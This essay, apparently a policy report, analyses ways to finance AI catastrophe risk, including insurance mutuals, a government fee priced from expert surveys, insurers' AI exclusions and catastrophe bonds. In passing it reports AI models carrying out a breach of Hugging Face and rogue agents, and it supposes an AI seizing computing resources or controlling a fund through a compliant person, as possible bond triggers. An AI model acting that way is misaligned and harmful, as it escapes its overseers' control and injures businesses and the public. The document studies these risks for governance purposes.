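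Trout proposes that developers form a mutual and insure one another. The mutual would return any leftover money to them, so cover should be cheaper. It could also pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone, since all its members would benefit. Trout hopes competitors would be hard to fool about one another's safety, and that the mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as nuclear industry bodies do. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly through a pool. He expects a pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than a mutual, but considers it a good second choice.

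A mutual owned by the largest developers might also set standards that newcomers couldn't meet. Cochrane suspects that established companies welcome regulation for this reason. According to Trout, American law shields insurers from many antitrust claims but would not let the mutual arbitrarily refuse a competitor. A safety rule that only a very large company could afford might be harder to challenge.

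A mutual of a few developers would also have less money than the nuclear industry does. Five developers could match the nuclear industry's shared layer if each promised about $3.2 billion, but to raise $500 billion, each would have to promise $100 billion, which is everything the invented firm has.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI policies in ways that encourage safety. Trout shares some of their concerns but thinks even crude prices would help, because a premium based only on a company's size and how widely it uses AI would still make expansion more expensive. It would, but careful and careless developers would pay the same, which is Weil's objection to a tax on model size.

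### How far the available cover goes

The invented firm will buy its $3 billion precaution only if its wealth and insurance total at least $600 billion. It has $100 billion of wealth, so it needs $500 billion of cover. At a fair price, that cover would cost $5 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the limit. If the insurer could see the precaution and priced it correctly, the premium would fall by $2.5 billion. The firm's own expected loss would fall by $0.5 billion, so the total saving would be $3 billion, just enough to cover the cost of the precaution.

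Trout estimates that no company now holds as much as $20 billion of liability cover, even across several policies. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would save the firm only $0.6 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion if it had no insurance. With the $2 billion of his narrow mandate, it would save $0.51 billion. American property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses on every home, car and business they cover. A single $500 billion policy would put almost half of that at risk.

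An insurer could also require the firm to take the precaution, but it would have little reason to insist on one that cost the firm $3 billion. A policy that pays out $2 billion in the disaster costs the insurer an expected $20 million a year, so halving the chance of disaster would save it only $10 million a year. Even with $20 billion of cover, it would save only $100 million a year.

An insurer would care more if the same precaution also prevented smaller accidents. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that used up a $2 billion policy, and the precaution halved that chance. The insurer would save an average of $100 million a year, which is ten times as much but still a small fraction of the cost. Compulsory insurance on this scale could get developers to improve testing, security and containment where that is fairly cheap, but not to give up a profitable model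 because of a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

Whether the insurer or the developer pays first also matters. If the $20 billion policy pays first, the developer can cause $20 billion of harm and lose only what it later pays in higher premiums. Weil would prefer the insurance to start only after the developer has used up its own money, which would preserve the developer's reason to be careful. But the insurer would then have little interest in smaller accidents, which are the ones it could learn from.

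In 2024 Trout thought the main problem was that companies would be unable to pay damages, but he no longer does. After looking at the leading companies' finances in 2025, he concluded that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt giants such as Microsoft, though it might bankrupt many start-ups. He also doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Competition and overconfidence seemed more important to him. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover, and his conclusion doesn't apply to a disaster fifty times as large.

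Some developers are worth much more than the invented firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had a market value in the low trillions of dollars in 2025, by Trout's figures. Shareholders with that much to lose would have reason to buy the $3 billion precaution even without insurance, if they believed the 1 per cent estimate. The victims might still go unpaid, because the shares could be nearly worthless after the disaster. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, precautions that halved the risk would be worth up to $50 billion a year to society, but only $10 billion to the shareholders of a company worth $2 trillion.

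### A government fee for uninsurable risks

Governments tend to become the insurer of last resort whether they plan to or not. After a catastrophe they will help victims and may rescue an important industry, and companies that expect this have less reason to be careful. Trout argues that the government should at least charge companies for this protection. His 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would require developers to pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. In return, the government would take on their liability for disasters too large for private insurers.

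The fee would depend on the expected harm. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts surveyed perhaps once a year would estimate how likely those disasters were. The experts would include the developers, and a company that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until the next one.

Suppose the invented firm remained liable for the first $100 billion of its trillion-dollar disaster and the government covered the other $900 billion. A fair fee would be $9 billion a year. If the precaution halved the fee, the firm would save $4.5 billion, plus $0.5 billion on its own expected loss. The total of $5 billion equals the precaution's full value to society, so the firm would buy it. Nobody would need $500 billion in reserve, because the fee deters the firm even if the government could never pay for the disaster.

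A fee can therefore deal with extinction, which ordinary insurance cannot. In Weil's gamble, the fee would be $80 billion, more than the $50 billion the developer expects to gain, so the developer would not go ahead. But the fee depends on experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, and people who study AI risk disagree about that chance by far more than a factor of ten. If the experts put it at one in ten million instead of one in a million, the fee would be $8 billion and the developer would go ahead.

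The fee also has to fall when a developer takes more care. Trout recommends basing it on "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended only on that, two developers with equally large training runs would pay the same, and the invented firm would again save only $0.5 billion by taking the precaution. Trout criticises the old nuclear fee, which depended on a plant's power, for the same fault. In 2025 he was just as critical of the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. His AI fee would avoid the problem only if the experts also judged each developer's safeguards.

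### Paying experts to tell the truth

Surveys usually give people little reason to think hard or answer honestly, and developers would have a strong reason to play down the danger. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

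For example, the survey might ask 100 experts whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. On average they predict that 25 will say yes, but 40 do. "Yes" is 1.6 times as common as predicted, so the experts who chose it earn a bonus. "No" gets 60 answers instead of the predicted 75, so those who chose it do worse. In Prelec's version, experts also earn more for accurately predicting how others will answer.

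This rewards honesty because people can use their own opinions to help estimate what others think. An expert who believes the danger is high probably has a reason, such as a worrying test result, and other experts may have seen similar results. She will therefore expect more people to agree with her than the group as a whole predicts, since the group includes people who have seen nothing worrying. So she should expect to earn the bonus by giving the answer she believes, but only if she thinks most of the others will be honest too.

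A developer might still lie, because a lower fee could be worth billions. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. He would also make sure most experts were independent, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. But ignoring a developer's answers about its own model would exclude the expert likely to know most about it. The developer's answers would also still affect its competitors' fees, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger from them.

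The experts could be perfectly honest and still be wrong, because the method compares their answers only with one another and not with what actually happens. If they had all relied on the same mistaken study, they could honestly report the same mistake, and some would earn bonuses for it. Trout says both this method and his plan for spending the money need more testing.

### Spending the fees on research

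Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which matches private contributions with public money. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects that several developers supported. The government would calculate a project's total funding by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the sum.

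If one developer gave $4 million to a project, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The match is meant to make up for the benefit to everyone else that a company ignores when deciding what to give. This benefit is probably larger when many companies want the same research.

The formula is easy to exploit. The developer with $4 million could secretly give three others $1 million each to contribute, and the government would then add $12 million to a project that only one company wanted. Trout recognises that contributors could collude, or that one could pretend to be several. With only a few frontier developers, false identities would be fairly easy to spot, but private deals might not be.

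Fees spent on research would not be available to pay victims. If a disaster happened, taxpayers would have to fund the payments the government had promised, unless it had kept some of the fees in reserve. Research may still be a good use of the money, since it might prevent a disaster too large for any reserve to cover.

### A market instrument or a tax?

Trout calls the scheme "market-based" because experts compete to give the best estimates and research projects compete for money. He also accepts that the fee is, "from another angle", a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others. "Tax" is the better description, because developers would have to pay and could not look for a cheaper insurer. Officials would also decide which models to include, which disasters to ask about, how much each would cost and whom to survey. The government could still set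 a better tax with this survey than by relying on its own officials.

The main weakness is that the people who set the price don't lose money if it is wrong. A private insurer that underestimates a danger has to cover the loss, but if the survey underestimated one, taxpayers would pay and the experts would keep their bonuses. Political pressure could also keep the fee low, especially if the government saw its AI companies as vital to national security. Governments have a poor record of setting such fees. Trout notes that the American flood insurance programme has struggled to charge the right prices, and that the terrorism programme charges a roughly flat rate, and only after an attack.

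The tax would also make policy depend on someone's estimate of the odds, which Hanson wanted to avoid. If the experts put the invented firm's risk at 10 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, the fee would be $90 billion and would probably close the firm down. Unlike damages, the fee would be due even if the disaster was never going to happen.

Trout intends the scheme to be temporary. He would give it an expiry date or make private companies take on more of the risk as they became able to, much as reactor owners gradually took over risk from the government.

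## What insurers are doing about AI risk

Private insurers are still far from taking on that kind of risk. Many are trying to shed AI risks they never meant to cover, while a few specialists sell small policies written for AI. These decisions matter even where no law requires insurance because, as Trout notes, the liability system operates in practice through insurers.

### Silent coverage

Most business insurance policies never mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a client harmful advice, its professional liability policy may pay because nothing in the wording excludes it. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, silent coverage accounted for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March. Insurers have not priced this risk and mostly don't know how much of it they hold. Nearly half the underwriters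 surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Silence in a policy is also risky for customers, who may learn only after an accident that they aren't covered. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised security chiefs to check how their companies' policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what a rogue AI agent does. The advice appears in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

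### Writing AI out of the policy

Insurers have started to add AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for use from January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have since filed to exclude AI, and CSIS reports that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, secured the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

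W.R. Berkley's exclusion has the broadest wording and applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. Narrower exclusions may be hard to enforce. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that an insurer may struggle to prove that AI was used in a cyberattack.

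A chart in the CSIS analysis compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Cover is available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. These counts make the gap look larger than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Still, some of the risks fall outside every standard policy. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which it confirmed eleven days before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

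### Policies written for AI

Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a specialist policy that pays if an AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla AI covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million in cover and requires certification against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. AXA XL has added AI cover to its cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes a small business that only uses ChatGPT.

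*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls these products expensive and often narrow. Even so, more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed said they would accept premiums at least 10 per cent higher in return for AI cover. But Carrier Management (2025) reports that the keenest buyers were heavy users of AI and companies that had already had serious incidents. This points to adverse selection, in which an insurer that charges everyone an average price attracts the riskiest customers and drives away the careful ones.

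The companies that build the models can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive that keeps the risk doesn't help a developer pay damages it couldn't otherwise afford, because the money still comes from the same company.

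Developers also use contracts to leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business can recover from it to the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A business that had paid $1 million in that period and lost a $20 million lawsuit over the model's advice could recover at most $1 million from OpenAI. It would need insurance for the rest, and insurers are withdrawing that cover.

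### Why AI is getting harder to insure

Trout led the July study with 36 co-authors, including Weil, Anderljung and employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not all endorse every claim. AIUC would benefit from many of the study's recommendations and produced some of its figures, including an estimate that poor insurance could cost the American economy about $200 billion over a decade. AIUC reached this estimate by changing one score in an International Monetary Fund model and assuming that the effect on output would be roughly proportional.

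The study finds that AI is becoming more reliable for routine work but harder to insure. From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of AI incidents doubled each year while its index of AI use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. The data are noisy and cover only a short period. Over roughly the same years, the worst incidents became more expensive. In 2022 a typical incident was an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false claims in Google's AI search results had lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing AI companies over deaths.

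Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. The length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. An insurer that prices next year's policies from last year's accidents is using data from much weaker systems than the ones it will cover.

Businesses that use AI also depend on a few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a fault in one model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 1 in 500. If all the customers rely on one model and lose money only when it fails, the expected cost is still $10 million, but there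 is a 1 in 100 chance each year that the insurer will owe $1 billion. It would have to hold far more capital and charge customers for it.

Many applications can switch to another company's model when their usual one stops working. That helps with an outage, but not with a defect that nobody notices until claims arrive. For now, insurers keep coverage limits low and often exclude losses caused by the underlying model. To enforce that exclusion, they need detailed logs that show whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault. Because of the exclusion, people can learn little from customers' premiums about which developer's models are safest.

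### Pricing from tests, and the limit of private cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims. Its outline of a price is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a claim, probability comes partly from the tests, and exposure can reflect how much the customer uses the system. Two other factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the customer's industry. The accumulation factor adds a charge for failures that could hit many customers at once.

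Suppose a claim costs $100,000 on average, one task in a million leads to a claim, and an agent performs five million tasks a year. The expected loss is $500,000. If the three adjustments together raise this by half and the profit margin is 25 per cent, the premium is $1 million. If tests showed the agent failing twice as often, the premium would double, and the customer would have a good reason to fix the agent. The accumulation factor is the hardest to set. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of many businesses depending on a few models.

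According to the study, large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, at least 20 times the present limit of $50 million, if there were better tests, shared incident data and common standards. Insurers would have to share data that they usually keep from competitors. They have done so before, for example with claims against American anaesthetists, which researchers used to work out safer practices. Insurers gave discounts of 15 to 25 per cent to anaesthetists who adopted them, and deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The study attributes much of the improvement to the project. But the project relied on records of many past injuries, which don't exist for a disaster that has never happened.

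Even in the study's optimistic scenario, private insurers would offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. The invented firm needs ten times that amount before it will buy its $3 billion precaution. The study places AI-assisted bioterrorism and loss of control over AI in the range that private markets can't cover. According to the study, no institution can insure against extinction, but covering smaller disasters with related causes might help to control the risk. Hanson and Weil's proposals to charge for near misses rely on the same connection between smaller events and extinction.

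### A test with nine criteria

CSIS worries instead that American companies will use less AI if they can't insure it. Its analysis relies on nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they are random, how large they could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about them than the insurer. The other four concern the insurance: whether premiums are adequate, whether coverage limits are acceptable, and whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and with the law.

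Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the test to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives. AI failed three criteria, had difficulty with five and passed one. CSIS's detailed account lists the three failures as the largest possible loss, the average loss and the customer's superior knowledge, but its opening summary lists frequency instead of average loss. The average loss is hard to estimate because the amounts vary so widely. False output cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries.

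CSIS considers the knowledge gap the most fundamental failure. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist, and CSIS argues that closing this gap would make the other problems easier to fix. Better information would help insurers set prices, but even an insurer that knew everything about the invented firm couldn't pay for its trillion-dollar disaster.

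The analysis makes four proposals:

- The federal government would build a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance regulators would agree on how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar duty for cyber risks from 2019.
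- Congress would prepare a version of the nuclear scheme for AI catastrophes, but wait for incident data before setting the amounts.
- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards, so that insurers could rely on the results.

The nuclear scheme would need a new definition of an accident to cover AI. A reactor fails in one known place, whereas a faulty model could injure people through thousands of businesses that use it. A vague legal definition could delay payments. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

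Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS research. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as companies shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still want repeat business, whereas an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money.

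### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Sharkey and Abraham (2025) predict that fears about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Silent policies already cover some AI liability, and they expect specialist policies to grow as cyber insurance did. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion in the United States alone, while the July study puts it at about $16 billion worldwide. They also want courts to consider different kinds of AI harm separately. That seems sensible, since an insurer can cover a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian without knowing how to price bioterrorism.

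More liability insurance could also be expensive. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. Broad strict liability would make businesses insure some of the same losses again and pass the cost on to customers. The extra safety might not be worth the higher prices. This argument is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, where the victims' own insurance would cover little of the harm.

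Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, and its commercial success doesn't show that it prevented attacks. In 2012 the American government brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would push companies to improve their security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

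Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that insurers avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers. Claims records also didn't always show which safeguards a company had, because insurers' lawyers kept information secret after attacks. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

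The evidence on the other side comes mainly from the industry. Geneva Association (2026) cites one survey in which 96 per cent of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and another in which 76 per cent had invested in security in order to apply. Security companies ran both surveys, which measured spending, not attacks. The Geneva Association also cites a study in which companies that regularly tested their response plans made fewer breach claims, but such companies may be more careful in general.

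Insurers may do more to improve companies' security by refusing cover than by offering discounts. The insurer Allianz refused to insure an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other faults. The Geneva Association concedes that a $10,000 premium discount is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

In his January 2026 reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some required protections, including multi-factor authentication. CIO Dive reports that insurers are pressing customers to tighten their security. Insurers have probably made many companies adopt a few basic protections, though there is much less evidence that they reduced attacks overall. They also acted late, and the July study suggests that earlier minimum standards might have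 spread multi-factor authentication sooner and lessened the ransomware surge. Insurers could recover from that mistake by raising premiums the next year, but doing so would be little use after a foom.

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports now, although they admit that regulators will also struggle to know which safeguards work. Trout and CSIS agree about reporting, and the July study recommends making reports of severe incidents compulsory. But CSIS also wants Congress to shield the reports from use in lawsuits, and victims would need that information to claim the near-miss damages that Hanson and Weil propose.

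## Catastrophe bonds and other contracts that pay out after an AI disaster

When a risk is too large for insurers to hold, they sometimes sell part of it to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose a Florida insurer wants an extra $100 million to pay claims after a major hurricane. It sets up a separate company, a "special purpose vehicle", which sells $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and other investors. The vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the investors receive whatever the collateral earns, plus a payment from the insurer known as the spread. If a major hurricane hits, the vehicle gives some or all of the collateral to the insurer, and the investors lose that money. If none hits before the bond matures, usually after three to five years, the investors get their $100 million back.

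At the end of August 2026, the average spread on catastrophe bonds was 5.05 per cent and the safe assets held as collateral earned 3.81 per cent, according to Artemis, a news service that tracks these bonds. At those rates, investors in a $100 million bond would receive about $8.9 million a year. The average expected loss was 2.5 per cent, so they would expect to lose $2.5 million a year and keep $6.4 million, compared with $3.8 million from the safe assets alone.

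This design deals with part of the judgment-proof problem, because the money is already in the vehicle when the disaster happens. It also makes cover expensive. An insurer can promise more than it holds because its customers will not all claim in the same year, but a bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. Partly for this reason, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

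### Bonds sponsored by AI developers

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers. Weil takes the risk of human extinction seriously. Reti has a business interest in the idea because, according to his AI Frontiers profile, he heads Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk.

Under their plan, a frontier developer would take the place of the Florida insurer. It would pay investors every year, and the investors' collateral would pay for harm after a defined AI catastrophe, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damaged the power grid. Developers might want this protection because they already face lawsuits over deaths. Governments could also require a minimum amount of bond cover for a licence. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) had suggested that such a market might develop in response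 to society-wide AI incidents, but Reti and Weil want to start it before one happens.

A bond with a fixed interest rate would give the developer no reason to be careful, since investors would bear the loss. Reti and Weil would therefore add a surcharge based on the developer's score in a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Independent assessors would score the developer's safety practices, much as credit agencies rate borrowers, and a safer developer would pay less. The developer would also have to publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits so that investors could judge the risk they were taking on.

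In 2025 a North Carolina insurance association set a precedent for rewarding prevention when it sold a $600 million catastrophe bond that encouraged measures to reduce damage before a disaster. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze 2025) reports that several earlier attempts had failed. But assessors know more about protecting houses from storms than about making an advanced AI system safe. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium might run the AI index. Weil later objected to verifiers that developers choose and pay, and the same objection could be made to a consortium.

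### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year. Investors also want to be paid for uncertainty, so the pricing in AI Frontiers adds the expected loss multiplied by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The coupon here is the developer's yearly payment as a share of the cover. Reti and Weil think a large developer might pay about $10 million a year, since it already spends hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would together pay $50 million a year. That would support about $350 million of cover at a coupon of 14 per cent, or $500 million at 10 per cent.

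Bond traders calculate the multiple slightly differently, dividing the whole spread by the expected loss (Artemis, *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*). A multiple of 4 to 6 would then mean a coupon of 8 to 12 per cent, and the same $50 million would support about $417 million to $625 million.

Either way, the payout would be small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. $500 million would cover 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion loss. If each developer had its own bond and only one was responsible, that developer's $70 million to $100 million would cover at most 0.1 per cent. OpenAI reportedly already has more conventional insurance than that. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 5 per cent of the loss.

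Covering the whole $100 billion would require developers to pay $10 billion to $14 billion a year and investors to put up $100 billion. The entire catastrophe bond market first passed $66 billion in November 2026 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*), and most of that money covers natural disasters.

The small premiums also limit the effect of the index. The hypothetical developer would have to spend $3 billion a year to halve its 1 per cent chance of disaster. If its bond cost $10 million, a perfect score that made the bond free would save it only one three-hundredth of the $3 billion. The developer might pay for an outside audit to improve its score, but the saving would not justify paying for the precaution.

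A large compulsory bond could change that with less cover than ordinary insurance would need. At Reti and Weil's prices, investors charge five to seven times the expected loss, so a bond of $71 billion to $100 billion would cost the hypothetical firm about $5 billion a year. If the precaution halved that price, the firm would save $2.5 billion, plus $0.5 billion on its own expected loss, which is just enough to pay for the precaution. Insurance priced at the expected loss would have to cover $500 billion to have the same effect. But the bond would be larger than today's entire catastrophe bond market, and investors would have to trust the precaution enough to halve their price.

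### When the bond should pay

A bond could pay when a court orders the developer to pay damages. The payment would closely match the developer's legal liability, but victims might wait years for it, and until then investors would not know whether they would get their money back. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident. The developer would also have less reason to contest weak claims if investors were paying. Still, investors accept contracts whose payout depends on the sponsor's own losses. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), contracts with these "indemnity" triggers accounted for 81 per cent of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026.

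A contract with a "parametric" trigger pays faster because payment depends on a measured event. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system that gains access, by itself, to more than a set amount of resources. It is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A system might seize a billion dollars' worth of computing power without hurting anyone, or cause a long blackout using very little computing power. A reader of AI Frontiers also asked whether an AI system would control a fund if the account was in the name of a person who obeyed the system.

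*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. The paper considers a fault in one widely used model that hurts many businesses at once. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may have little to do with how much those businesses lose. Even for natural disasters, parametric triggers accounted for only about 3 per cent of the money raised in the second quarter.

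Under foom liability, a developer could save money by concealing a near miss. A parametric bond, which pays out when a measured event occurs, would encourage disclosure because the developer might receive money for reporting one. But a developer short of cash might also be tempted to set off the trigger deliberately, and it would hold much of the evidence.

The bond could instead pay out when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain level. Nobody would have to prove which company's system was responsible. But one careless developer could trigger every developer's bond, so investors would charge careful developers for that risk too. Reti and Weil hope the risk index would restore some of the price difference between careful and careless developers.

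Someone would also have to add up the losses. For American storms, the data company Verisk estimates them from information supplied by insurers and others. Industry-loss triggers accounted for 15 per cent of the money raised in the second quarter. Nobody keeps a comparable count for AI, and deciding what to include would be harder. The same reader asked, for example, about a biological weapon that a person sets off after AI has helped someone obtain it.

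Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured technical failure would move the collateral into escrow until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose letting each developer choose its own trigger. Their bonds are meant to cover unpredictable behaviour by present systems, and they deliberately leave extinction aside. They expect investors to demand higher interest if a trigger is too vague or too narrow. That is plausible for vague triggers, but investors should accept lower interest for narrow ones, because a bond that rarely pays victims is safer to own. In their own model, investors accept lower interest when the bond pays out only for more severe harm. So if bonds were compulsory, a developer could save money by covering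 only very unlikely disasters, unless a regulator set minimum terms.

Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six arrangements to appear, before only a government backstop. They think bonds will become plausible once insurers have enough incident data to define a trigger. That could be too late for foom. Another AI Frontiers reader objected that none of the triggers would work after the worst catastrophes, because there would be no courts, measurement or industry. In that case, the bond could have helped only beforehand, if high yearly payments had persuaded the developer to take more care.

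### What unsold bonds would reveal

Reti and Weil argue that it would also be informative if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, because this could mean the risk of an AI catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

A lack of buyers might mean that investors think the AI is too dangerous, but they could have other reasons to stay away. They might not understand the trigger, or might suspect that the developer knows something they don't. They also charge extra for unfamiliar risks, so bonds with the same coupon can carry different levels of danger. A 12 per cent coupon could be six times an expected loss of 2 per cent, or three times an expected loss of 4 per cent.

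Cyber bonds show how large this extra charge can be. The insurer Chubb paid 5.4 times the expected loss on its latest one, down from 6.7 in 2024, while property bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025. The rating agency AM Best, quoted by Artemis, saw possible evidence that the premium for novelty had shrunk but was not sure it had gone. Chubb's latest bond covered total losses over a year, which should normally have raised the multiple. Someone who judged cyber risk from the price alone could have mistaken investors' growing familiarity for a fall in the risk.

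Demand for cyber bonds is also a poor measure of cyber risk because the market is thin. Artemis reports that only three public deals had appeared in 2025 when the rating agency S&P reviewed the market, all from companies that had sold such bonds before. The largest so far raised $300 million.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose many co-authors include Weil, is more cautious about what bond prices could reveal. It points out that the product is complicated and that developers know far more than investors, so someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Comparing bonds would probably be more useful than looking at one price. If two developers sold bonds with identical triggers and one had to pay investors twice as much, investors would be treating that developer as roughly twice as dangerous, even if nobody knew how much of either price was compensation for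 the bonds' novelty. The comparison would leave out the risk of extinction, because an investor who feared it would have no reason to demand a higher coupon when her other investments would be just as worthless.

### Losing money when technology shares fall

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably push down the shares of AI companies just as bondholders lost their money, and many investors would be exposed to both losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared. It also warns that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a wider slowdown.

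Reti and Weil recognise the problem and suggest that investors could buy the bonds while betting against technology shares. This could work, but it costs money. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of AI bonds with a 12 per cent coupon and expects technology shares to fall by 40 per cent in a catastrophe. To cover the loss of its $100 million, it would have to bet against $250 million of shares. If there was no catastrophe and the shares rose by 10 per cent in a year, it would lose $25 million on that bet, about twice the $12 million coupon. Buying options that paid only in a crash would limit the loss but use up some of the coupon.

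The bonds would suit funds that own few technology shares or already expect them to fall. Other investors would probably want a higher coupon than cyber bonds pay, so the same money would buy less cover. At a coupon of 20 per cent, the five developers' $50 million would support only $250 million of cover.

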